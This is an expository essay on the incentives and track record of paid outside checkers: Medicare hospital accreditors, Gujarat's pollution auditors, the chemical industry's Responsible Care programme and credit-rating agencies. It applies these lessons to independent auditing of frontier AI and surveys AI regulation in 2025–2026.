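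Deemed status made accreditation far more valuable. In 2002, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Medicare* (2004), the Joint Commission accredited 82% of the hospitals in Medicare, and those hospitals received about $98 billion for treating Medicare inpatients. (The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, investigates federal programmes for Congress.)

The Joint Commission's authority over hospitals came from the Medicare statute itself, so only Congress could take it away. Other accreditors needed approval from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, and CMS could put them on probation or withdraw its approval. GAO suggested that Congress consider ending the Joint Commission's exception, and the Joint Commission did not object. Congress ended it in 2008. Since a transition period expired in July 2010, the Joint Commission has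 had to apply to CMS for approval like its competitors, and each approval lasts at most six years.

### A survey from start to finish

An accreditor's standards must be at least as strict as Medicare's "conditions of participation", which cover matters such as infection control, fire safety and nursing. For example, a hospital must have 24-hour nursing that a registered nurse provides or supervises. Accreditors can add their own requirements.

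The hospital applies for accreditation and pays a fee, whereas the government funds inspections by state agencies. The accreditor's surveyors then arrive unannounced and must return within 36 months. They read patients' records, watch staff at work and interview staff and patients. A surveyor may also retrace one patient's route from the emergency room to the operating theatre and the ward, to see whether each department passed on what the next one needed to know.

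Surveys are meant to be unannounced, but in a memo to state inspectors and accreditors, CMS (2026) reported that some accreditors had given facilities advance notice or let them choose periods when no survey would take place.

Medicare grades the problems that inspectors find by severity. A condition-level deficiency substantially limits a hospital's ability to provide adequate care or endangers patients' health and safety, while a standard-level deficiency is less serious. The most urgent grade is "immediate jeopardy", for a breach that has caused or is likely to cause serious injury or death, and the accreditor must report it to CMS within two business days. The hospital must correct the problems and show that it has done so, and inspectors return to check after a serious finding.

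If a hospital fails to correct the problems an accreditor finds, the accreditor can withdraw its accreditation. The hospital can then ask the state agency to inspect it and can stay in Medicare if it passes. Only the government can end a hospital's Medicare agreement, so the most an accreditor can do is leave the hospital to public inspectors. CMS has also found that some facilities kept their accreditation after CMS had expelled them from Medicare.

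The public can look up whether a hospital has accreditation but usually can't read the survey report. Federal law restricts CMS's release of most accreditors' reports, although state agencies' findings about hospitals are public. In 2017 CMS proposed making accreditors publish their reports, then dropped the plan because of that law.

### What state inspectors found afterwards

CMS long checked accreditors by having state agencies reinspect a sample of hospitals within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. GAO examined 500 of these "validation surveys" of Joint Commission hospitals from fiscal years 2000 to 2002. The state inspectors found serious deficiencies, meaning failures to meet at least one of Medicare's conditions, in 157 hospitals. The Joint Commission had missed them in 123 of these (78%).

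About half of the individual deficiencies the accreditor missed concerned the building, especially fire safety. At a hospital in Alabama, several exits had no emergency lighting, and nobody had done the required annual inspections of the fire alarms and sprinklers. Other missed deficiencies concerned patient care. At a hospital in Texas, state inspectors found that staff were not preparing and administering drugs as the law required.

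The Joint Commission called the findings misleading. Its president told American Medical News (2004) that the hospitals had met 98% of Medicare's requirements.

That figure is compatible with GAO's. State inspectors checked about 11,000 conditions across the 500 hospitals, or 22 each, and found 241 failures, which is about 2%. But a hospital that must meet 22 conditions will often fail at least one. If the failures had been spread at random, about 39% of hospitals would have had one or more. The actual share was 31%, because the failures were concentrated in fewer hospitals. The 98% figure is not very reassuring, since a hospital that meets every condition except infection control can still be dangerous.

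Other objections are stronger. The Joint Commission argued that state inspectors interpreted the conditions differently and that hospitals had fixed some problems before the state arrived. CMS tried to account for timing by counting a deficiency as missed only if it had probably existed during the Joint Commission's earlier visit. But GAO did not count problems that the Joint Commission found and the states missed, so its comparison could only make the Joint Commission look worse.

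The state inspectors were also inconsistent. In California, Illinois and Ohio, they found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of the hospitals they visited. In Florida and New York the figure was below 10%, and in Louisiana it was zero. Hospital quality probably does not vary that much between states. GAO's comparison is good evidence that private surveyors often missed serious problems, but it does not establish that public inspectors would have done better in their place.

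CMS summarised such results as a "disparity rate", the number of hospitals where the accreditor missed something serious divided by the number reinspected. For GAO's sample, the rate was 123 out of 500, or about 25%. A rate of 20% would have triggered a review of any other accreditor's authority.

GAO warned that the disparity rate could hide poor performance. An accreditor can look good simply because state inspectors are lenient. If the states had found serious deficiencies in only 50 of the 500 hospitals, and the Joint Commission had still missed 78% of them, the rate would have fallen below 8% even though the Joint Commission was no better at finding them.

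The rate was still high in fiscal year 2019, averaging 42% for hospitals across all accreditors, down from 47% the year before. CMS suspended these reinspections during the pandemic and had not resumed them by June 2026.

### Whether patients do better

Accreditation could improve care even if it misses many problems, because hospitals prepare for it. In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) compared patient outcomes at 3,337 accredited hospitals with those at 1,063 hospitals that state agencies inspected. They used 4.2 million Medicare admissions for 15 medical conditions and six types of surgery, and adjusted for the patients' age and illnesses and the hospitals' size, type and location.

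| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues concluded that accreditation had no meaningful association with mortality. Because they were testing several outcomes, they set a stricter threshold for significance (p < 0.0125), which the difference in medical deaths (p = 0.03) did not meet. The stricter threshold is a sensible guard against false positives, but missing it does not show that the difference is zero. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points, and the central estimate of 0.4 points amounts to four deaths per 1,000 admissions.

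The cause of any difference is harder to identify because the two groups of hospitals were so unlike. Among state-inspected hospitals, 93% had fewer than 100 beds and 62% were rural, compared with 34% and 10% of Joint Commission hospitals. Statistical adjustment can reduce that problem but not remove it. Lam and colleagues expected hospitals with more money to choose accreditation, which would have made accreditation look more effective than it was.

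The results suggest that letting hospitals choose a private inspector over a public one has not visibly harmed patients. According to a government summary of Lam and colleagues, the two kinds of inspection may have become similar, which would make similar results unsurprising. Joint Commission hospitals also did no better than those that used its competitors. Every hospital in the study was subject to private or public inspection, so the results cannot show what would happen without any.

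In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a column in the bulletin of the surgeons' college, Pellegrini (2019) objected that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is meant to improve. The objection is partly reasonable, because some safety measures, such as fire doors, are important but will hardly ever affect 30-day mortality. But it is still fair to ask whether fewer patients die when an accreditor promises safer care.

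The strongest causal evidence concerns the inspection itself. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compares patients admitted during Joint Commission survey weeks with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after, using data from 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. The comparison relies on the surveys being unannounced, which means patients do not choose their admission dates to coincide with them.

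Of the patients admitted during survey weeks, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or roughly 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted in survey weeks. When the researchers shuffled the survey dates at random 1,000 times, the real drop was larger than 99.5% of the changes that the shuffled dates produced. In major teaching hospitals, mortality was 5.93% for survey-week admissions, down from 6.41% for other weeks.

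The surveyors' presence therefore probably saved lives, but nobody knows how. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of a common hospital infection, in deaths after cardiac arrest or in standard measures of patient safety. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, Barnett compared the effect to drivers slowing down when they see a police officer.

The benefit disappeared when the surveyors left. With one survey week every three years, a reduction of 0.12 points in that week averages less than a thousandth of a point over the three years. The study provides little evidence on whether holding accreditation makes a hospital safer, but it suggests that surveyors see hospitals at their best, which may be one reason they miss problems.

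Other research is mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review from 2021, covered 24 studies of patients' outcomes, of which 15 reported benefits and five found none. Many such studies compare hospitals that comply well with hospitals that comply badly. A well-run hospital is likely to both comply well and get good results, so these comparisons may not show that accreditation helps. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) found that hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission had slightly better scores for recommended treatment, but four of the five researchers worked for the Joint Commission.

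A better test is to follow hospitals before and after accreditation and compare them with others over the same period. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) used this design and found no significant overall improvement. Deaths in hospital may even have risen, perhaps because accredited hospitals began to receive sicker patients, although the evidence for that explanation was weak. Mexico's scheme differs from the American one, so the result does not establish whether accreditation works under Medicare.

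### Medicare's new rules for accreditors

In June 2026 CMS published a rule tightening its control over accreditors, *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts* (2026). Once the rule takes effect on June 16, 2027, accreditors must use the wording of Medicare's conditions as their minimum standards, and their surveyors must take the same online training as state inspectors. If CMS expels a facility from Medicare, the accreditor must withdraw accreditation within five business days of being told.

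The rule also abolishes the old disparity rate. Instead, government surveyors will accompany and observe some of the accreditors' teams, generally with one government surveyor for each private one. CMS will then calculate a "process disparity rate" by comparing what the observers saw with what a proper survey should involve. An accreditor that scores badly must submit a plan of correction, which CMS can make public.

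Sending both teams at once spares hospitals a second inspection and settles the old argument about whether a problem existed on the day of the accreditor's visit. But private surveyors are likely to be more careful with a government surveyor beside them, just as hospital staff seem to be more careful during survey weeks. GAO made a similar criticism in 2004, when the Joint Commission tested a new survey method with its own observers in the room. The old reinspections came after the accreditor had left, so they tested its ordinary work. CMS can still order a separate survey of an accredited hospital, for instance after a serious complaint, but it will judge accreditors mainly on visits where they know the government is watching.

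CMS was also concerned about accreditors' consulting businesses. GAO's *Hospital Accreditation* (2006) describes a nonprofit affiliate that the Joint Commission has had since 1986 to advise hospitals. Some accreditors sell mock surveys, in which consultants rehearse the inspection and report what the real surveyors would find. An accreditor with a consulting business might overlook a client's problems to make its advice look effective, or exaggerate them to sell more advice.

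After the *Wall Street Journal* raised the issue in 2017, CMS investigated and asked for comments. About half of the 128 responses, mostly from accreditors and the facilities that used their consultants, denied there was a conflict. Many respondents also said CMS already had an adequate policy requiring accreditors to keep their accrediting and consulting businesses apart, but CMS had no such policy.

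Under the new rule, an accreditor may not sell a mock survey to a hospital before the hospital's first accreditation survey or in the 12 months before a later one. The accreditor must also employ separate consulting staff, and its surveyors may not advertise the consulting service. Anyone who has worked for a hospital or held a financial interest in it within the past two years may not take part in that hospital's survey. Until the rule takes effect, federal regulations do not prohibit accreditors from selling consulting to the hospitals they inspect.

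When CMS (2026) announced the rule, its administrator, Mehmet Oz, said, "who watches the watchmen? The answer is, we do". But hospitals will still choose their accreditor, pay it and be free to switch to another, just as companies pay the credit-rating agencies that grade their debt. The ban on taking part in surveys also does not expressly cover accreditors' board members, even though CMS observed that most board members have ties to facilities the accreditor inspects, often as senior managers.

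### Certifying how hospitals use AI

In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit founded by clinicians. CHAI's early members included Google, Microsoft and university hospitals. The Joint Commission and CHAI promised guidance and a certificate for hospitals that use AI, and claimed to reach more than 80% of American healthcare organisations.

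The Joint Commission and CHAI published the guidance that September. It is not binding, as Yoo, Ratican and colleagues explain in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*. It covers governance, privacy, data security, safety incident reporting, and risk and bias assessment. Hospitals should also test AI tools locally and keep monitoring them, according to ASHE's *Joint Commission unveils first AI guidance*. Local testing matters because a tool that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients or scanners.

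The certificate, called Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare, followed in June 2026. Coronis Health's *New Joint Commission AI Certification* lists five areas that a hospital has to address:

- governance of AI
- management of data
- reduction of risk and bias
- monitoring and validation of safety and performance
- transparency, education and training

Hospitals that the Joint Commission does not accredit can apply too, as MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification* notes.

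According to the law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), the Joint Commission assesses whether the hospital has sound governance and responsible practices. It does not certify the AI products themselves. This resembles IATA's audit, in which auditors check an airline's procedures without inspecting its aircraft. A certified hospital could still buy a faulty alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The certificate is useful only if the hospital's own tests and monitoring would catch the fault. The assessment also puts no direct obligation on the company that built the tool.

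Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a network in New Jersey, was the first health system to earn the certificate, which it announced in July 2026. The network says patients can ask their care team to explain how AI may support their care.

The Joint Commission shares this market with URAC, which accredits health insurers and pharmacies, among others. URAC said in April 2025 that its Health Care AI Accreditation was on track for the third quarter of that year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *The Joint Commission, CHAI Partner on AI Best Practices, Certification* (2025).

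A hospital can ignore the Joint Commission's AI certificate and still keep its ordinary accreditation, and with it deemed status and its Medicare income. The certificate is like the surgeons' Minimum Standard before 1965, in that a hospital can gain some prestige by meeting it but does not need it to get paid. CMS could change that by writing similar requirements into Medicare's conditions, which every accreditor would then have to enforce.

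Courts could also give the guidance some legal force. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), the Illinois Supreme Court let a jury consider accreditation standards when deciding whether a hospital had been negligent. A patient harmed by a hospital's AI tool could try to use the Joint Commission's guidance in the same way, even if the hospital had never applied for the certificate.

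## What keeps a paid auditor honest: evidence from factories, chemicals and credit ratings

In most outside audits, the company picks the auditor, pays the bill and decides whether to renew the contract, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing income. A hospital that finds its accreditor too strict, for example, can hire another one.

A hypothetical example shows how strongly an auditor can be tempted to pass a client that should fail. Suppose the client pays $2 million a year and would normally stay for five years, so the relationship is worth $10 million. If a failing report raises the chance of losing the client by 60 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor $6 million in expectation. If someone catches a false pass only 5% of the time, the penalty must exceed $120 million to deter it, because 5% of $120 million is $6 million. If someone catches it half the time, a penalty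 above $12 million is enough.

The calculation is crude. It exaggerates the temptation by treating fees as profit and ignoring auditors' scruples, and understates it by leaving out the money an auditor can save by not doing the work. But it shows why severe punishments may achieve little when detection is rare. An auditor with ten such clients has $100 million in future fees to lose, so at a 5% detection rate even the loss of its licence would not be enough to deter it. A court could award more than that in damages, but a firm is "judgment-proof" against damages it can't pay, so the excess would not add to the deterrent. At a 50% detection rate, losing two clients would be enough.

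The problem can arise even when all auditors are honest. If they differ in how strict they are, and companies hire the lenient ones, the strict ones go out of business.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution control board. The rules were strict on paper. A plant that submitted no report risked closure, an auditor that filed a false one could lose its certificate, and no audit firm could check the same plant for more than three years in a row.

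In practice, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), whereas a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The board assumed the reports were unreliable and hardly looked at them.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the board to fix this. They took all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

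- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised money for, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

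Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, where the auditors did not expect to be checked. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution that includes soot. They had put 73% in a narrow band just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. The colleges found 59% over the limit and only 19% in that band.

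Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules overstated the share of readings within the limit by 29 percentage points. The new rules cut that figure by about 80%, to roughly 5 points.

Better incentives, rather than better auditors, seem to explain the change. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two sets and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a compliant reading at a plant under the new rules. Firms that had been shading their results for one client reported much more truthfully about another once their pay no longer depended on that client. At least in Gujarat, this counts against some researchers' argument that auditors who are close to a client can't be impartial however hard they try.

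Plants also cut their pollution under the new rules. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network to which the economists belong, puts the reduction at 28% for air and water pollutants together. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few very dirty plants under the old rules also raised the estimate. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

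Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished. When the board's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator could punish plants and was willing to do so. If the reports had gone to a body that could only criticize plants, they might have had no effect.

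The trial can't show which part of the design produced the results, because the researchers tested random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together from the start and added the accuracy bonus in the second year. The sample was too small to test each part separately. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher pay without repeat checks would have given auditors more money for the same false reports, and repeat checks without random assignment would have left auditors with a reason to be known as lenient. There is some weaker evidence that the bonus had an effect of its own, since the pollution levels auditors reported jumped when it began, and only at the plants under the new rules.

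Gujarat's board acted on the recommendations to allocate auditors at random and pay them a predetermined fee, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the trial. Since 2015, software has assigned the auditors, so neither they nor the board's officials can influence who audits which plant. The plants pay the fixed fee themselves. J-PAL's description of the new system mentions neither repeat checks nor accuracy bonuses. If the board left them out, its scheme is cheaper than the one that worked in the trial and may not work as well.

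India's national government has also taken up the idea. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules for a national profession of environmental auditors. The rules require random assignment, bar auditors from checking projects in which they have a financial interest, and allow the government to ban those who falsify data. They leave fees to later guidelines. An auditor's listed functions also include audits assigned by the project's own developer, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique on the blog Law and Other Things, argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

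### The chemical industry's promises

Gujarat had auditors who were not doing their job. The American chemical industry tried to improve its safety record without any auditors at all.

In the 1980s, the public's opinion of chemical companies collapsed, especially after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so one careless firm could hurt the reputation of all of them. In 1989 the industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

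Members promised to follow ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes covered areas such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency planning with local communities. They specified activities but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the assessment, and the association filed it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but by the time of the best-known study of the programme, it had not expelled anyone for failing to meet the codes.

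*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of companies in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with those of other chemical companies. The data came from a federal database to which factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals, and covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those companies were members in 1990, but they were mostly large. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size in its part of the industry.

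Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved more slowly than non-members afterwards. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, and its rate of improvement rose after 1990, but members improved no faster than they had before.

The difference between members and non-members was no longer significant when King and Lenox used a stricter statistical model that compares each company with itself over time. That model is not very informative here, since it relies mainly on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. The safest conclusion is that there is no sign that Responsible Care made members clean up faster, though it may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside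 it.

Without sanctions, a dirty company could join to improve its image, a problem economists call adverse selection. It could then do very little while remaining a member, which they call moral hazard. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, because after an accident a member could cite the programme as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. They also note that the association was protecting the industry's reputation, which it could do by changing public opinion without changing the factories. Antitrust law also limited the penalties that competitors could impose on one another.

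King and Lenox contrast this with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. It had fewer members and they competed less, but it was also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice sent the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

The chemical industry eventually accepted outside checks. Responding to the research, an industry representative said that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included third-party verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes get their power to discipline members from campaign groups or the threat of regulation,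 and often use third parties to check compliance.

Responsible Care closely resembles the Frontier Model Forum, which also has no serious penalties. One difference is that the law required chemical companies to report their emissions to the government, in a form that two business professors could analyse. Without those reports, members' self-assessments would have been the main evidence of how the programme was going.

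### Credit ratings before and after 2008

An outside checker does not solve the problem if the company can shop around for one. Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for these grades, but in the early 1970s the main agencies began charging the issuers (the companies and banks that sell the debt). This did not seem to do much harm for ordinary corporate bonds, because an agency had thousands of clients and no single one paid enough to justify risking a scandal.

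Mortgage securities were different. In the 2000s, banks bundled home loans into bonds, then bundled slices of those bonds into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A small number of banks arranged most of the deals, so each was a valuable repeat customer. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion and then hire the most generous. Outsiders found the securities very hard to evaluate, and a bad rating might not be discovered until years after the agency was paid. In the earlier calculation's terms, the fees at stake were large, the client could easily leave, and the chance of detection was low.

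Public rules added to the demand for high ratings. Regulators let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, and many funds could buy nothing else. An issuer that paid for a top rating was buying access to a market, much as a hospital buys access to Medicare when it pays for accreditation. When house prices fell, the agencies downgraded many of these securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash, found that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that rating.

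Some of this was honest error, since many people who earned nothing from ratings also failed to foresee a nationwide fall in house prices. But Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to bias as well. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing CDOs judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid one. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

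Later reforms changed many details of this arrangement but not its core. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to charge upfront for their initial reviews, so that an agency would earn something even if the bank hired another one. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the issuers they rated, created an office to examine the agencies every year, and told federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules.

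Congress also tried to make the agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in official offering documents. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings in those documents. That threatened to freeze the market for asset-backed bonds, whose documents had to include ratings, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) quickly said it would not enforce the requirement to include them.

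Issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities, as they did before the reforms. In 2010 the Senate voted for a public board that would assign agencies to complex securities, somewhat like Gujarat's random draw, but the final law sent the idea to the SEC for study, and the SEC did not adopt it.

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that private AI verifiers would repeat this failure. Under most current proposals, developers would select and pay the organisations that certify them. Weil, a law professor who would give the job to insurers instead, expects competition between verifiers to lower standards, because a developer that wants a lenient verifier will find one.

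### When fear of punishment is enough

Defenders of company-paid auditing reply that an auditor's only real product is its credibility. An auditor that passes a dangerous company may lose its other clients and its licence, and the victims may sue it.

In a companion paper on Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even in that market. Weil accepts that Underwriters Laboratories tests electrical goods honestly, although manufacturers now pay for the work. He attributes this to the customers, who want rigorous tests because they are usually the people a faulty product would injure. Frontier AI lacks that safeguard because its harms can fall on people who aren't customers.

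Auditors in Gujarat could already lose their licences before the trial, but they made up their readings anyway because hardly anyone was checking. The risk of damage to a firm's reputation also deters the people who sign its reports only if they expect to suffer along with the firm. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, had revenue of about $9 billion a year, of which Enron provided $52 million in 2000, so it had far more to lose than any one client could pay it. It still approved Enron's misleading accounts, and it collapsed in 2002. One likely reason it approved them is that the partners who handled Enron depended on that client much more than the firm did.

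Liability can also be slow. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle government claims that it had inflated its ratings of mortgage securities. Many of the deals were about a decade old by then.

Reputation, licences and liability therefore seem to keep auditors honest when false passes are discovered fairly often and soon, and when the person who signs the report could lose more than the client's business is worth. It also helps if the report's readers are the ones at risk. Frontier AI doesn't obviously meet any of these conditions. There are only a few developers, so each would provide a large share of an auditor's income, and a model that passed a weak test may do no visible harm for a long time.

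Weil also objects that a government would need expertise to police the verifiers, and that its lack of this expertise was the reason for using them. This is a serious problem, but Gujarat suggests that it is smaller than it looks. The engineering colleges there repeated only a fifth of the readings, and anyone could then compare the two numbers. Parts of an AI audit could be rechecked in the same way, such as whether a safeguard stops a known attack or whether a company ran the tests it reported. A judgment that a model is safe enough to release would be much harder to recheck, because two competent evaluators might honestly disagree.

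### Who assigns, pays, rechecks and publishes

| Scheme | Who assigns the checker | Who pays | Who rechecks | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | Hardly anyone | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, trial | The researchers, at random | A central pool, at a set rate | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings | The plant and the regulator |
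| Responsible Care, 1990s | Nobody, as members assessed themselves | The member | Nobody | The association |
| Credit ratings, before 2008 | The issuer | The issuer | Nobody outside the agency, as a rule | Everyone |

The most direct remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the company, because an auditor that can't lose the client by failing it has little to gain from a false pass. Random assignment is easy with dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, but AI has only a few developers and perhaps a few qualified auditors, so someone would probably have to match them by expertise. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, suggest appointing auditors from a pool in this way. Duflo and colleagues recommend assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business.

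Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They found that government bodies were more directly involved where the information was sensitive, the checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could get hurt. They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests of AI models and leave much of the auditing of company governance and security to private firms under public oversight. They described how governments have divided auditing between public bodies and private firms but did not measure which division worked best, so their study is weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial.

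The money can still come from the company, as it does in Gujarat today, as long as the company can't adjust or withhold the fee after seeing the result and the fee covers the cost of the work. Developers could voluntarily set up a fund that pays auditors on these terms, although the White House accord of September 2026 doesn't address auditor independence.

Repeat checks can be few, but they should be unannounced and take place after the auditor has left. The Gujarat visits met both conditions, as did the old reinspections of American hospitals, which Medicare's new rules replace with observers. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that their whole reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced $7,300 in benefits, mostly from reduced pollution. A repeat check on a frontier model would cost far more, and the developer would have to give a second team the same access as the first.

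Publishing audit results is not enough to keep auditors honest, and audits can work without it. Credit ratings were public, but investors relied on them because they could not easily tell a good rating from a bad one. The Gujarat reports went only to the plant and the regulator, and they still reduced pollution. Publishing the results of each auditor's repeat checks would probably be more useful than publishing verdicts alone, because clients, insurers and regulators could see which auditors had been wrong.

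## Public regulation of AI in 2025 and 2026, and why private substitutes were proposed

Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator read them and could close factories. Few regulators have comparable power over frontier AI developers. Between 2024 and 2026, American and European governments blocked, weakened or postponed several rules that would have given regulators some of that power. Many of the proposals for private certifiers and standards bodies date from the same years.

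### Rules that governments blocked, weakened or delayed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it selected models by their cost and computing power rather than by how people used them, and that this could give the public false confidence about smaller models. Within months, California had another bill, SB 813, which was based on private certification instead.

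In Washington, the argument was over whether states should regulate AI at all. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that he considered burdensome. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but state legislators drafting new AI laws now had to expect federal lawsuits.

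New York enacted a weakened version of its RAISE Act. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amended act drops the ban and caps fines for repeat violations at $3 million.

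The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers far more than frontier models. Its requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, largely because the technical standards that companies needed to comply weren't ready. The EU moved the date to December 2, 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028.

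Governments may be closer to agreement than this record suggests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills, foreign rules and voluntary frameworks up to June 2026, finds that the broad outline of frontier regulation is becoming clear. But states and countries still disagree about definitions and scope, and such disagreements have often stopped legislation.

### What remains on the books

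| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for frontier developers | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, but takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
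| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2, 2025; the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026 | Document the model; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315, according to Amodei. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, and Anthropic supported all three state laws.)

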